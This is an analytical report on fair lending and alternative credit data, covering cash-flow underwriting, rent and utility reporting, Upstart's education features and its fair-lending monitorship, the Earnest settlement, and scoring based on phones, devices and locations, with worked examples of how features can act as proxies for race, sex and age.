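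The next table shows what happened to different groups when the researchers added cash-flow data to the machine-learning model with bureau data.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Approved before, 3% cut-off | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent serious delinquency | 0.758 | 0.762 | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| No serious delinquency | 0.857 | 0.861 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Low or moderate income | 0.843 | 0.849 | 43.0% | 42.0% |
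| Middle or upper income | 0.884 | 0.886 | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| Black or Hispanic | 0.871 | 0.874 | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| White | 0.885 | 0.886 | 71.5% | 71.9% |

People with recent delinquencies gained the most, presumably because a healthy bank account is good evidence that the trouble has passed. People on low and moderate incomes lost approvals in every model to which the researchers added cash-flow data. Zhao and Cochran stress that these models also approved fewer low-income people who went on to default, but that reduction was small compared with the loss of approvals. Among 1,000 low-income applicants, of whom 50 would default, as in the sample, adding cash-flow data to a credit score by logistic regression cuts approvals from about 414 to 382 and approved defaulters from about 3.1 to 2.6. Nearly all of the net 32 people who lose approval would therefore have repaid. Even if defaults were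 three times as common, fewer than two of the 32 would be defaulters. A cautious lender may still prefer the new model, since any 3% cut-off turns away many people who would repay, but the lost approvals harm low-income borrowers.

"Low income" here also means low income as recorded in linked accounts. The researchers classified people by whether more than $51,000 had entered those accounts over a year, excluding transfers between them. Someone who has an account she hasn't linked, or who spends cash wages without depositing them, appears poorer than she is in both the researchers' classification and the model's data.

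Adding cash-flow data to bureau data barely changed the racial gap. The adverse impact ratio for Black and Hispanic borrowers went from 0.82 to 0.81 in the logistic regression and stayed at 0.84 in the machine-learning model. Most of the small improvement from 0.82 to 0.84 came from switching to machine learning. Income didn't fully explain the racial differences in default. Among people on low and moderate incomes, 5.1% of Black and Hispanic borrowers and 4.5% of white borrowers defaulted, and above that level the rates were 2.4% and 1.6%. Some of this may reflect income differences within such broad bands. But when default rates differ by race among people with similar incomes, a model that excludes race can use income partly as a proxy for it.

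All of these racial comparisons rely on race and ethnicity that the credit bureau inferred from first names, last names and ZIP codes, using rules such as treating the prefix "Mc" as Irish. The bureau says the method is 94% accurate across more than 130 groups, but the researchers couldn't check this because they received no names or addresses. Because the samples were small, they combined Black and Hispanic borrowers, so a gain for one group could hide a loss for the other. They left Asian borrowers out of the comparison.

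Zhao and Cochran published no results for people with thin files, because the dataset had only about 2,000 people with no score under the most widely used models and about 3,000 with scores but at most two credit accounts. The data also exclude people whom every lender refused. The training and test months came from the same prosperous year, which tends to make the new models look better than they are and leaves their performance in a recession unknown.

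The checking-account rule also removed some people with few or irregular deposits. To stay in the sample, a person needed at least two deposits, five payments and $500 in total payments in every 31-day window for six months. A retiree who lives on one monthly benefit payment fails that test, and so does a gig worker after one bad month. Zhao and Cochran acknowledge that the rule excluded some people on lower incomes, but their checks suggested the effect was minimal. Still, features based on regular income seem most likely to go wrong for people with irregular deposits.

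### Do cash-flow features stand in for race?

The 2025 study measured accuracy and approvals but did not test individual features as proxies. FinRegLab's 2019 study looked for proxies, using data from six lenders and cash-advance companies: Petal, Oportun, LendUp, Brigit, Kabbage and Accion. Five supplied records on more than 90,000 loans, and the sixth supplied its own analysis of more than 20,000. The measures the companies used could include the ratio of income to expenses, the minimum balance and the frequency of negative balances.

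Courchane and Baines (2019), two consultants at Charles River Associates, carried out the analysis in *The Use of Cash Flow Data in Automated Credit Underwriting*. Where the data allowed, they estimated borrowers' sex, and estimated race and ethnicity from surname and address. They then checked whether the cash-flow measures still predicted default among people likely to belong to the same group. This is a sensible test because a pure proxy, like the grocery feature, loses all its predictive value within a group. The cash-flow measures remained predictive within groups, to a fairly consistent degree across them, and Courchane and Baines concluded that the measures were predicting credit risk rather than standing in for demographic traits.

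For summary measures such as balances and income, that is good evidence against the worst case but weaker evidence against partial proxies, because a feature can predict default within every group and still get some of its weight from differences between groups.

Errors in estimating race also make a proxy harder to detect. Suppose an analyst selects 100 people as members of G, but 20 of them are not. At the rates in the grocery example, 49 of the 100 shop at the chain, and 14.8% of them default, compared with 11.3% of the other 51. Shopping at the chain seems to predict default within the group, but only because the group includes nonmembers. Courchane and Baines reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by selecting people with a relatively high probability of membership.

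FinRegLab's analysis doesn't show that cash-flow measures in general avoid creating a disparate impact, although FinRegLab wrote that the results suggest this. Predicting default helps to justify using a measure, but the measure can still lower one group's approvals. The default data also covered only people who had received loans. The lenders withheld the underlying bank records, and FinRegLab agreed not to identify individual variables, so its findings can't be extended to remittances, donations or the shops people use.

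### Rent, utility and phone bills

Lenders can see rent, utility and phone payments on bank statements or through credit bureaus. A landlord or utility can report only on-time payments to the bureaus, or it can report late ones too. Reporting both gives lenders more information and lets reliable tenants prove that they pay on time. It mainly harms households that pay late and then catch up. Households that never pay are often already in credit bureau records, because the company sends the debt to a collector who reports it.

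Suppose 1,000 renters without credit scores apply for loans. 800 always pay their rent on time and have a 5% risk of default, while the other 200 sometimes pay late and have a 15% risk. Half of the reliable payers have their on-time rent reported. The lender rejects applicants whose estimated risk is above 8%.

| Approved | No rent data | On-time payments only | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time (800) | 800 | 400 | 800 |
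| Sometimes late (200) | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Without rent data, everyone has the average risk of 7% and gets a loan. With full reporting, the lender refuses the 200 late payers, 170 of whom would have repaid. Reporting only on-time payments does more harm here, because the 600 people without a rent record have an average risk of 8.3% and the lender refuses them all, including 400 who have never paid late. The lender can avoid this by using on-time rent only to raise scores and ignoring missing records. If the cut-off were 10% risk, nobody would lose a loan under on-time reporting, but full reporting would still exclude the 200 late payers.

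Some groups are more likely than others to pay bills late. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, 11% of adults said they had struggled to pay bills because their income varied, as did nearly 20% of those with incomes under $50,000. Many states restrict utility shutoffs in winter, so a family may sensibly put off the gas bill until spring to afford food or rent. Under full reporting, that could be recorded as several months of delinquency. A tenant who lawfully withholds rent until the landlord makes repairs could also look like a defaulter. More reporting also creates more chances for error. In a 2012 FTC study that FinRegLab cites, 26% of participating consumers found potentially material errors in their credit files, and 5% obtained corrections large enough to move them to a different risk tier.

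For up to seven years, a credit bureau can report a late payment to every lender that checks the applicant's file, usually without the income and balances that help explain it. An applicant who shares her bank statements may reveal the same late payment, but she shows it to one lender, who also sees her income and balances.

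## What happened when lenders scored applicants by school and job?

An applicant's college or employer mostly shows a lender how other people with the same background have done, while a bank statement shows what the applicant earned and spent. Lenders that scored applicants by school or job have had to defend the practice to civil rights groups, senators and a state attorney general. The best-documented dispute is over Upstart.

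Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014 to reach people with short credit histories. Applicants without a credit score could qualify if they had a degree or were studying for one, and the model also used their college, degree and current job. A recent graduate may have borrowed little but be about to earn a good salary, so education looked like a way to find safe borrowers whom credit scores overlook. Upstart's chief executive told a House committee that a more accurate model approves more people because it identifies the small fraction who are unlikely to repay (Girouard, 2021).

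In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a nonbinding statement that it did not currently intend to take fair lending action over the company's model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) recounts Upstart's evidence that its average interest rate was 16.7%, compared with 23.4% under a hypothetical model that used ordinary credit features. But the comparison covered only people who had taken Upstart loans, so it probably overrepresented people Upstart's model treated well. In 2019 the CFPB published further results that Upstart had reported and the CFPB had not replicated. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and between 23% and 29% more in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Even if these figures are right, such similar gains could have changed the ratio between any two groups' approval rates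 by only about 5%.

### The test with three colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's prices. KPBS (2020) reported that the Center posed as a 24-year-old man in New York who worked as a financial analyst and made $50,000 a year. He wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. The Center requested repeated quotes, changing only the college he had attended.

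According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), one borrower would have paid $3,499 more over five years as a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, than as a graduate of New York University (NYU). As a graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, he would have paid $1,724 more than as an NYU graduate. The center noted that about 90% of Howard's students are Black, compared with 6% of NYU's.

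Upstart disputed the result. It counted 26 quotes over two and a half months, of which the Center had published three. All 26 used one real person's credit report. Both that report and Upstart's model had changed during that time, and Upstart said these changes explained about half of the price differences. The Center replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its report covered. Even if Upstart was right, the college would have added about $1,750 to the Howard graduate's costs. Requesting quotes for both colleges on the same day, and doing so several times, would have separated the effect of the college from the other changes.

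Upstart also pointed out that the Howard quote was better than about half of the 26, so the model had evidently not singled out Howard. It further objected that no two real applicants would match on all of the model's 1,500 or more features. That misses the purpose of the test, which held everything else constant to isolate the effect of the college. The Center produced good evidence that the choice of college affected the price. But three quotes are very little evidence of how much more Black graduates paid overall, and a white Howard graduate with the same finances would presumably have received the same quote.

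### What a college's average tells a lender

Five Democratic senators then asked Upstart and other lenders how they used education. Upstart answered that its model considered a college's group, not the specific college. It sorted roughly 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average SAT or ACT scores of incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of the ranking. In July 2020 the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, wrote to Upstart that its use of education data had an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers.

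Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, ask readers to imagine students taking the SAT knowing that their scores will affect their credit. The feature Upstart described to the senators instead rated a graduate by the scores of the students who entered her college, regardless of her own score.

Suppose 1,000 graduates of each of two colleges take out loans, and 12% of those from the first college default, compared with 6% from the second. Suppose also that 90% of the first college's borrowers are Black, as at Howard, compared with 6% of the second's, as at NYU. A lender that knew only which college each borrower had attended could predict default with an AUC of 0.59, not much better than guessing, which scores 0.5. It could predict whether a borrower was Black with an AUC of 0.92. The lender would treat everyone from the first college as twice as risky as everyone from the second,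 although 88% of the first college's borrowers repay.

Few pairs of colleges differ in racial makeup as much as these two, but the pattern is more general. In a 2020 review, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren reported that minority students are concentrated in colleges with lower average test scores and higher default rates. A college's average also becomes less useful once the lender knows the applicant's own income, debts and payment record. The analyst in the Center's test, for example, already had a salary. The average is easiest to defend for students who have no earnings yet. Climb Credit, a student lender, told the Senate Banking Committee that it used expected income after a program to calculate a future debt-to-income ratio.

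Regulators had objected for years to lenders' use of one such average, the cohort default rate. The US Department of Education publishes this rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. In 2007 New York's attorney general compared lenders' use of it to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole neighborhoods. In 2014 the student lender Sallie Mae agreed to stop using it under an order from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator.

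Upstart's own tests had nonetheless found no unlawful bias, and the CFPB reported in 2019 that the results showed no disparities that required further analysis. Tests that compare outcomes for whole racial groups can easily miss harm to graduates of particular colleges. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.92. If one in 20 of the Black applicants attended a historically Black college, and a college ranking cuts their approval rate from 46% to 36%, the ratio falls only to 0.91. A reviewer could check for this harm without knowing any applicant's race by counting the historically Black colleges in the bottom half of the ranking. Upstart had the ranking, so its reviewers either had not made this count or had accepted the result.

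### Regrouping the colleges

In 2020, Upstart changed the feature to group colleges by their graduates' average income instead of using test scores. It also adjusted, or normalized, the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. By Upstart's count, more than 400 colleges qualified.

Suppose that graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of all other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Without the adjustment, it would have ranked below a college in the other group whose graduates earn $48,000.

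Normalizing removes the average difference between the two sets of colleges, so it probably helps many graduates of historically Black colleges. But it does nothing for a college just under the 80% line. If 75% of a college's students are Black and its graduates earn $44,000, the model still places it 12% below average. Federal law uses a lower threshold, counting a college as Hispanic-serving when 25% of its students are Hispanic, but Upstart rejected the federal definitions because they would have covered too many colleges, including many University of California campuses. Black and Hispanic graduates of mixed colleges therefore get no adjustment, even if their college's average is low partly because employers pay minority graduates less. The model also uses the same college average for every graduate, whether she is a well-paid engineer or unemployed.

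### What the monitor tested

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor to test whether the model harmed any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict equally well. According to the first report, Upstart agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations for the term of the agreement. The monitor tested the model only after Upstart had regrouped the colleges, and it took no position on the Center's test, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the original complaint.

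The monitor published four reports under the same title.

| Report | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Background, with no tests of the model | None |
| November 2021 | Approvals and prices in early 2021; proxies for race and national origin | Approval gap for Black applicants; no likely proxies among individual features |
| September 2022 | Approvals up to early 2022; proxies for sex and age; alternative models | Approval gap persists; no likely proxies among individual features; one alternative probably good enough |
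| March 2024 | Upstart's changes and the final disagreement | Upstart adopts most recommendations but rejects the rule for judging alternatives |

The monitor investigated an approval gap further if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Only the gap for Black applicants met both conditions, in early 2021 and again a year later. The monitor did not publish the ratios. It compared approval rates without adjusting for differences in credit risk, so a gap was a reason to look for alternatives but did not prove a violation. In response, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Neither of the last two reports gives a figure for how much of the gap came from education.

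For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among applicants. It treated the result as important only above 0.30. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, Black applicants could receive rates 1.7 points higher on average and the result would still be below that threshold. The monitor found some disparities in rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the threshold. The parties' joint announcement, *LDF, Upstart, and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Second in a Series* (2021), presented these results as evidence that protected groups had not received unfair price offers. That conclusion goes too far, because differences below the threshold can still be unfair and cost borrowers money.

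Of the proxy tests, the one for age came closest to finding a problem. Relman Colfax (2022) tried to predict from Upstart's features whether a borrower was 62 or older. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding members of a group without flagging other people, rose from 0.06 without the features to 0.56 with them. Graduation year was among the strongest predictors of age. The monitor then trained Upstart's model separately on older and younger borrowers. Removing these features changed accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one group. Like FinRegLab's similar test of cash-flow measures, this result rules out the possibility that the features are only a proxy for age, but they could still partly act as one.

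For sex, the F1 score rose only from 0.65 to 0.75. The monitor did not consider this gain substantial, and no single feature contributed much to it. But the monitor acknowledged that it could not examine the combinations of features that Upstart's model forms internally, so it could have missed a complex proxy.

Upstart limited the age problem by capping features that measure time. For example, if a model treats all degrees earned more than 25 years ago alike, it can't use graduation year to tell a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old. The monitor recommended a tighter cap on graduation year, and Upstart adopted it.

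### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Because of the approval gap, the monitor searched for alternatives to the model by varying its features and settings. It judged their accuracy by Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
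| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either alternative model, while its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss. But the profit estimates rely on the existing model's predictions being correct, and the monitor found signs that this model overpredicted default. Judged only on how well it predicted default, Model 2 was essentially as good as the existing model. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor then recommended a rule for judging future alternatives, which Upstart refused to adopt.

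Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to compare the accuracy of two models. Suppose a lender's model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five slices of data, and an alternative model's error is exactly 5 points higher on each. Upstart's method compares the models slice by slice, so it would find the alternative clearly less accurate. The monitor's method uses the standard error, about 7 points here, to estimate how much the existing model's average of 1,000 could vary by chance. The alternative's average of 1,005 is within that range, so the monitor would accept it.

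Upstart has the better test of whether an alternative model is less accurate. But alternatives often are somewhat less accurate, because the lender has already tuned its existing model for accuracy. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and the monitor warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

The monitor's rule has a different weakness. Testing on more slices shrinks the standard error, so the same loss of accuracy can become unacceptable without costing anyone more money. The monitor put the standard error for Upstart's model at 10 points with five slices and about 5 with fifteen, though it thought the second figure was probably too low. Model 2 passes in both cases, but by only 0.2 points with fifteen slices. A limit on lost profit would address the business question more directly, though someone would still have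 to decide how much profit a lender should give up.

The monitor also tested an alternative on later loans. It was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made afterward. This supports the monitor's view that small differences in testing may not matter in practice, but the monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative, which may have improved its result.

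According to Relman Colfax (2024), Upstart had by the end adopted the monitor's 0.90 threshold and its method of testing for proxies. Upstart had also developed its own technique for reducing gaps, but because of the cost, it planned to apply it to approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it below 0.90. The monitor had not verified Upstart's claim that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart on how accurate an alternative must be.

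### Earnest's default rates, green cards and law-firm jobs

In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled a case against Earnest, a private student lender, under the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denied the allegations, which appear in the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, and no court decided whether they were true.

Earnest launched its refinancing loans in 2015, a year after the FDIC's order against Sallie Mae. Until September 2017, its scoring model used the cohort default rate, which is the default rate of the applicant's college. Staff had chosen the model's features and their weights by hand, believing they would predict default. The attorney general's first allegation was that using the cohort default rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement gives no figures, so outsiders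 can't judge how large the effect was.

The second concerned immigration. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused noncitizens without a green card, before considering their ability to repay. The attorney general made a more limited claim about this rule, that it created a *risk* of disparate outcomes by national origin. A blanket refusal treats a nurse with several years left on her visa the same as someone who has to leave next month, though a lender could reasonably worry that a borrower will leave the country when a visa expires.

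Jobs became part of the case because, until 2018, Earnest's employees could override the model. According to the attorney general, they had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them. They could offer better terms to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, on the theory that certain jobs, careers and degrees predict a high income.

A job is more closely connected to repayment than a college is, because its wages cover the loan. But if a lender already knows the wages, the job helps predict repayment only by indicating how stable they are and how they might grow, and it can also reveal sex or ethnicity. Most home health aides, for example, are women. If aides default more often because their hours vary, a score that uses occupation will also count against an aide whose hours are steady. Her bank deposits would show more directly how steady her income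 is.

There is much less public evidence about job features than about education. Upstart's agreement with the monitor treated its education features as public knowledge, but other features could stay confidential. The monitor named graduation year as a nontraditional feature that predicted age but withheld the name of the other category it had found.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, any bias in those decisions could have carried over to students who had never dealt with the employees who made them. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. In internal messages, employees discussed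 individual underwriters' biases and worried about misapplied adjustments. Applicants had less chance of noticing problems, because the list of reasons Earnest could give for a refusal sometimes omitted education features that had lowered their scores.

Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million, and the attorney general may decide whether any of it goes to borrowers. The company also agreed not to use cohort default rates or school rankings in any of its models, and to stop automatically refusing applicants without green cards. It must test its models every year, let employees report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions, and send the state regular compliance reports. The ban on cohort default rates had little immediate effect, because Earnest had stopped using them nearly eight years earlier. The annual tests probably matter more, because the settlement still lets Earnest use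 other education features, such as the type of degree.

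## What do phones, devices and locations reveal about who the applicant is?

A phone reveals less about an applicant's finances than a bank statement does, but potentially more about who the applicant is. The make of the phone is a fairly good sign of income. The apps, contacts and places recorded on it could reveal religion, ethnicity, national origin or sexual orientation. Researchers have often measured how well such data predict default, but seldom how well the data reveal protected characteristics. Two well-known tests of default prediction, one using data from a German online shop and the other from a South American phone company, are now old.

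### The German furniture shop

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied 270,399 purchases from an online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop delivered first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was in effect a short loan, typically of about €300. A purchase counted as a default if the shop passed the debt to a collection agency after three reminders, which happened with about 1% of purchases. The study covers only accepted customers, because the shop refused credit to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

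The shop had a credit bureau score for 94% of the purchases. It also recorded ten facts about each visit: the type of device, its operating system, how the customer reached the site, whether the browser blocked tracking, the time of day, the email provider, whether the email address contained the customer's name, whether it contained a number, whether the customer mistyped it, and whether the customer wrote names without capital letters. Several of these separated good payers from bad ones.

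| Feature | Safer customers | Default rate | Riskier customers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer | 0.74% | Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple) | 1.07% | Android | 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online | 0.51% | Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Time of purchase | Noon to 6 p.m. | 0.89% | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Email address | Typed correctly | 0.88% | Mistyped | 5.09% |

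The bureau score alone predicted default with an AUC of 0.683, the ten features alone with 0.696, and the two combined with 0.736. The two scores had a correlation of only about 10%, so each identified risky customers that the other did not. For customers without a bureau score, the ten features had an AUC of about 0.68 on data held back for testing, much the same as for everyone else. The German bureau may have used customers' sex and age, so its score is not quite the same benchmark as a US score.

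Berg and colleagues took the device and the email provider as signs of income. T-Online, for example, was an internet company with relatively affluent customers, and people got its email addresses by buying one of its packages. The researchers took shopping at night or arriving through an advertisement as signs of poor self-control, and using one's own name in an email address as a sign of concern for reputation. These are interpretations, because the shop had no data on income or personality. Income is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the features that cost money to change, such as the device, had an AUC of 0.61 by themselves, while the other features had an AUC of 0.67.

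The researchers also warned that regulators would ask whether such features stood in for race, sex, religion or national origin. The shop's data could be used to check only part of this. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), age scored 0.16 with email provider, 0.12 with device type and 0.10 with operating system. These links are weak but could still affect a score. When the researchers added age, region and month to the model, the weight on having a T-Online address shrank from −0.35 to −0.27. Nearly a quarter of the feature's apparent value had therefore come from one or more of those three, most likely age, because T-Online's customers were older than average. Sex had no significant effect on default once the other features were in the model, so inferring it would have done little to improve predictions.

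Some of the features detected fraud rather than an inability to pay. Between 10% and 15% of the defaults were fraud cases, and these more often involved email addresses with numbers, probably because fraudsters create addresses in numbered batches. Honest people also add numbers when their name is already taken, which is more likely if the name is common. A penalty for numbers could therefore fall more often on ethnic groups in which many people share a few surnames, such as Vietnamese and Sikh people.

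In the version they published in 2020, Berg and colleagues also looked at what happened when the shop began using the ten features in October 2015. The shop had already been using the bureau score for a group made up largely of orders above €1,100. The approval rate in this group barely changed, from 39.0% to 40.1%, while the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the shop could have contributed, but it suggests that the features were useful in practice as well as on past data.

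### The South American phone company

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, used call records instead. A phone company in a middle-income country wanted to move some prepaid customers to monthly bills, which meant giving each about $30 of credit a month. To learn who would pay, it made the offer to people with good credit records, bad ones and none at all, so the data include people whom many lenders would have refused. Of the 7,068 customers who accepted, 11% fell more than 15 days behind and lost the service.

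The researchers knew the time, length and other party of each call and text, and the location of the phone tower, but not the content. They turned about 16 weeks of records per customer into some 5,500 features, such as whether phone use was growing, how much it varied, whether it followed a weekly or monthly cycle, and how far the customer traveled. One reason to look for cycles is that someone with a monthly salary may spend on a monthly cycle.

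They first tested the models on customers from the same period as the training data. Then they trained the models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones. A random forest, one of the methods in the table, averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data and method | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau, logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| Call records, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.595 |
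| Call records, random forest | 0.710 | 0.631 |
| Call records, random forest within weeks | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Both sources, logistic regression | 0.772 | 0.616 |

The best result in the first column loses most of its advantage in the second. Call records can reveal the date, for example through a burst of calls on a holiday, so a model can learn that people who switched plans in a certain week defaulted more often. That pattern doesn't help with next year's applicants. The "within weeks" model avoids this problem by comparing customers only with others who switched in the same week. A lender considering this method should expect an AUC of around 0.6 rather than 0.76. Even that figure is rough, because the later test covered only one period and used shorter phone histories. The method still beat the credit bureau, which had little information about these customers.

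Björkegren and Grissen found that the method ranked borrowers by risk about as accurately among women as among men, and about as accurately outside the capital as in it, though with wide margins of error. This comparison didn't measure calibration, and a model that ranks people within a group well can still overestimate or underestimate the whole group's risk.

In their sample, the correlation between sex and repayment was −0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that here too, using call patterns as a stand-in for sex would have done little to improve a model's predictions. The correlation between age and repayment was also small, at 0.07, with older customers repaying slightly more often.

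### Later studies

Both studies predate most of today's lenders, and the email providers and phones that mattered in 2015 may mean something different now. More recent work has paid more attention to fairness. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 100,000 small loans from a Spanish online lender whose data included the applicant's browser, operating system, language setting and screen resolution. It found that a model could look fair between men and women, or between age groups, but less fair between narrower groups defined by several traits at once. Being a single parent and having children also mattered. The models also used bank transactions, credit files and personal details, so the study can't show how much of the unfairness came from the device data.

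There is less evidence from Africa, where lending by phone is common. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) presents a model built from survey data for Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The model predicts who has a bank account instead of who repays a loan, because no public African dataset records both loan defaults and protected characteristics. It combines a simple formula with a machine-learning correction that is harder to explain. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction that relied heavily on the correction, while men and women hardly differed. If a lender's model behaved the same way, rural applicants would more often get a refusal that the lender struggled to explain.

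### From phone brand to typing speed

The brand of a phone mainly reveals income. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. The brand is therefore also a weak indicator of ethnicity and sex, as is total income on a bank statement. It is a cruder measure than income, though. A cleaner whose sister gave her a secondhand iPhone looks richer than she is, and a well-paid engineer who has a cheap phone because he doesn't care about phones looks poorer.

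Installed apps can be much more specific. A prayer app reveals religion, a pregnancy tracker reveals pregnancy, and some dating apps reveal sexual orientation. In *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, Kelly and Mirpourian (2021) of the nonprofit Women's World Banking listed what 16 large credit apps, including Tala and Branch, had permission to read from a phone in December 2020. Some could detect which other apps were running, and some could read contacts, text messages, call logs or calendars. The list doesn't show whether scoring models used these data or how well the data revealed protected characteristics. Lenders did report that signs of gambling had helped predict repayment. Gambling losses can make a loan harder to repay, but when a family shares one phone, the gambler may be the applicant's son rather than the applicant.

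Contact lists probably reveal ethnicity and religion well, because so many names do. Even a feature that ignores the names themselves can penalize people for their language. Some lenders told Kelly and Mirpourian that applicants who capitalized the names in their contact lists were better risks. But the scripts used for Hindi and Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, have no capital letters. If a lender's software counts missing capitals as carelessness, it marks down an applicant who saves her contacts in Hindi, however careful she is.

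Where an applicant calls can reveal national origin, and Björkegren and Grissen included the country of the person called among the characteristics they extracted. The timing of calls reveals more about work. A market trader who earns money on market days will use her phone in a different rhythm from a clerk with a monthly salary, and a model that has learned to favor monthly rhythms may rate her as riskier even if she earns as much. In many countries this would also affect women more, because they are less likely to have salaried jobs.

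A location trace shows where a person sleeps, which can reveal ethnicity as a postal code can, and it can show which mosque or church she attends. Björkegren and Grissen used simpler measures, such as the number of places where a customer regularly used the phone. Customers with more of these places repaid somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.10). The researchers didn't test whether the measure revealed sex or health, but it seems likely to count against people who spend most of the day at home, including many disabled people and mothers of small children, whatever their income.

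What an email address reveals about a customer depends on how the lender builds the feature. The German shop recorded only whether the address contained the customer's first or last name, and customers whose addresses did were about 30% less likely to default. That yes-or-no feature reveals almost nothing about ethnicity. If a lender gave the whole address to a machine-learning model, the model would receive the name itself, which often reveals sex and ethnicity. The yes-or-no feature can still fail for some groups. A woman who becomes Anna Schmidt when she marries, but keeps the address a.meyer, no longer has a match. The software may also miss a match when a name from another alphabet has several spellings.

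The German study measured typing mistakes but not typing speed, for which there is much less evidence. Slow typing could be a sign of old age, a disability, an unfamiliar language or limited schooling. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) reports that 31% of Pakistani women who use the internet on a phone say difficulty with reading and writing keeps them from using it more. A lender that treats hesitation over a form as a sign of dishonesty or carelessness would misjudge many of them. It could also misjudge applicants delayed by a cracked screen or a slow connection.

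### Whose phone is it?

Lenders that use any of these features assume that the applicant is the person who normally uses the phone. This assumption fails more often for women. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, estimates in *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) that women in low- and middle-income countries were 7% less likely than men to own a phone in 2025 and 13% less likely to own a smartphone. The gaps vary a lot by country. The figures below for Kenya and India come from GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for Pakistan come from Hussain.

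| Country and year | Women with any phone | Men with any phone | Women with a smartphone | Men with a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | 93% | 95% | 42% | 50% |
| India, 2024 | 71% | 84% | 36% | 58% |
| Pakistan, 2025 | 68% | 93% | 40% | 57% |

In Kenya, a lender that uses text menus, which work on any phone, can reach women almost as easily as men. A lender that requires a smartphone app can reach five women for every six men in Kenya, and about three for every five in India. Women without smartphones never apply, so they aren't counted in the lender's adverse impact ratio, which could still be a perfect 1.0.

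Many women without a smartphone use someone else's. In Pakistan, 28% of the women who use mobile internet don't own a phone that can connect to it, compared with 4% of the men. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* adds that women in India and Ethiopia also depend on other people's phones much more than men do. To prevent fraud, a lender might accept only people who own the phone they apply from. If its applicants were typical of mobile internet users in Pakistan, the lender would consider 72% of the women and 96% of the men, a ratio of 0.75, before its model had scored anyone.

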